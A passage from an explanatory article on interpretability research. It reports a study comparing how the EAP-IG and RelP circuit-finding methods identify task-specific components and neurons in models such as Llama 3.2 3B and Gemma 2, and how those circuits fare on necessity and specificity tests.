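A component that every task relies on will easily pass a necessity test with a random control, but passing doesn't show how the model does addition as opposed to logic or science questions. The EAP-IG component circuits fit this description, with high necessity and almost no specificity gap. Circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, measured as the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. In Gemma 2, the circuits for true-or-false logic and the name task could even be identical.

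Li and Subramani examined the 17 components that all six tasks shared in Llama 3.2 3B. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head directed 76% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which carries no information about the task. Another attended to the parts of the prompt relevant to the task: digits in addition, names in the name task, and "true" and "false" in logic.

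Circuit size also affects specificity. For addition in Llama 3.2 3B, the EAP-IG circuit included all 28 of the model's MLP blocks. Silencing them all would ruin performance on almost any task, so a low specificity gap is expected. Including every MLP block also leaves none outside the circuit for a matched random control. The lack of specificity generally persisted when Li and Subramani halved the share of components they selected, but with only the top 1%, the addition circuit was specific in most models.

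These results also weaken the common inference that tasks with overlapping components use the same algorithm. In 2024, Merullo and colleagues found that the name task and a task about coloured objects shared 78% of their attention heads in GPT-2 Medium, and took this as evidence of a shared algorithm. But Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between addition and science questions, so shared components may mean only that both tasks need the same general-purpose processing.

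Neuron circuits did much better on specificity. Circuits for different tasks barely overlapped, except for those for the two halves of ARC. In Gemma 2 2B, the circuit for hard ARC questions had only about 170 neurons, yet silencing it removed more than half of the model's accuracy on those questions. The circuit for the colour task had almost 7,000. This difference in size makes the specificity gap harder to interpret, because silencing a large circuit may do more damage than silencing a small one whatever the task. The colour result is therefore weaker evidence than the ARC result, which is more convincing because silencing that small circuit did more damage than silencing most of the larger ones.

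### Two methods, two circuits

EAP-IG and RelP often selected different parts for the same task. The correlation between their component scores on the same prompt was only 0.36. Their circuits had an average overlap of 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. Two sets of 1,000 neurons with an overlap of 0.16 share about 276 neurons.

Changing the scoring method altered the component circuits more than changing the task did, since EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. RelP's component circuits also had an average necessity score of only 0.11, so EAP-IG was better at finding components that matter.

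The two methods found circuits of neurons with similar necessity scores, 0.49 and 0.50, and similar specificity gaps, even though the circuits had few neurons in common. As with minimal sufficient circuits, more than one set of neurons can pass the same test. A researcher who used only one method could find a set that a task needs, show that other tasks need it less, and still miss most of the neurons that the other method would have found.
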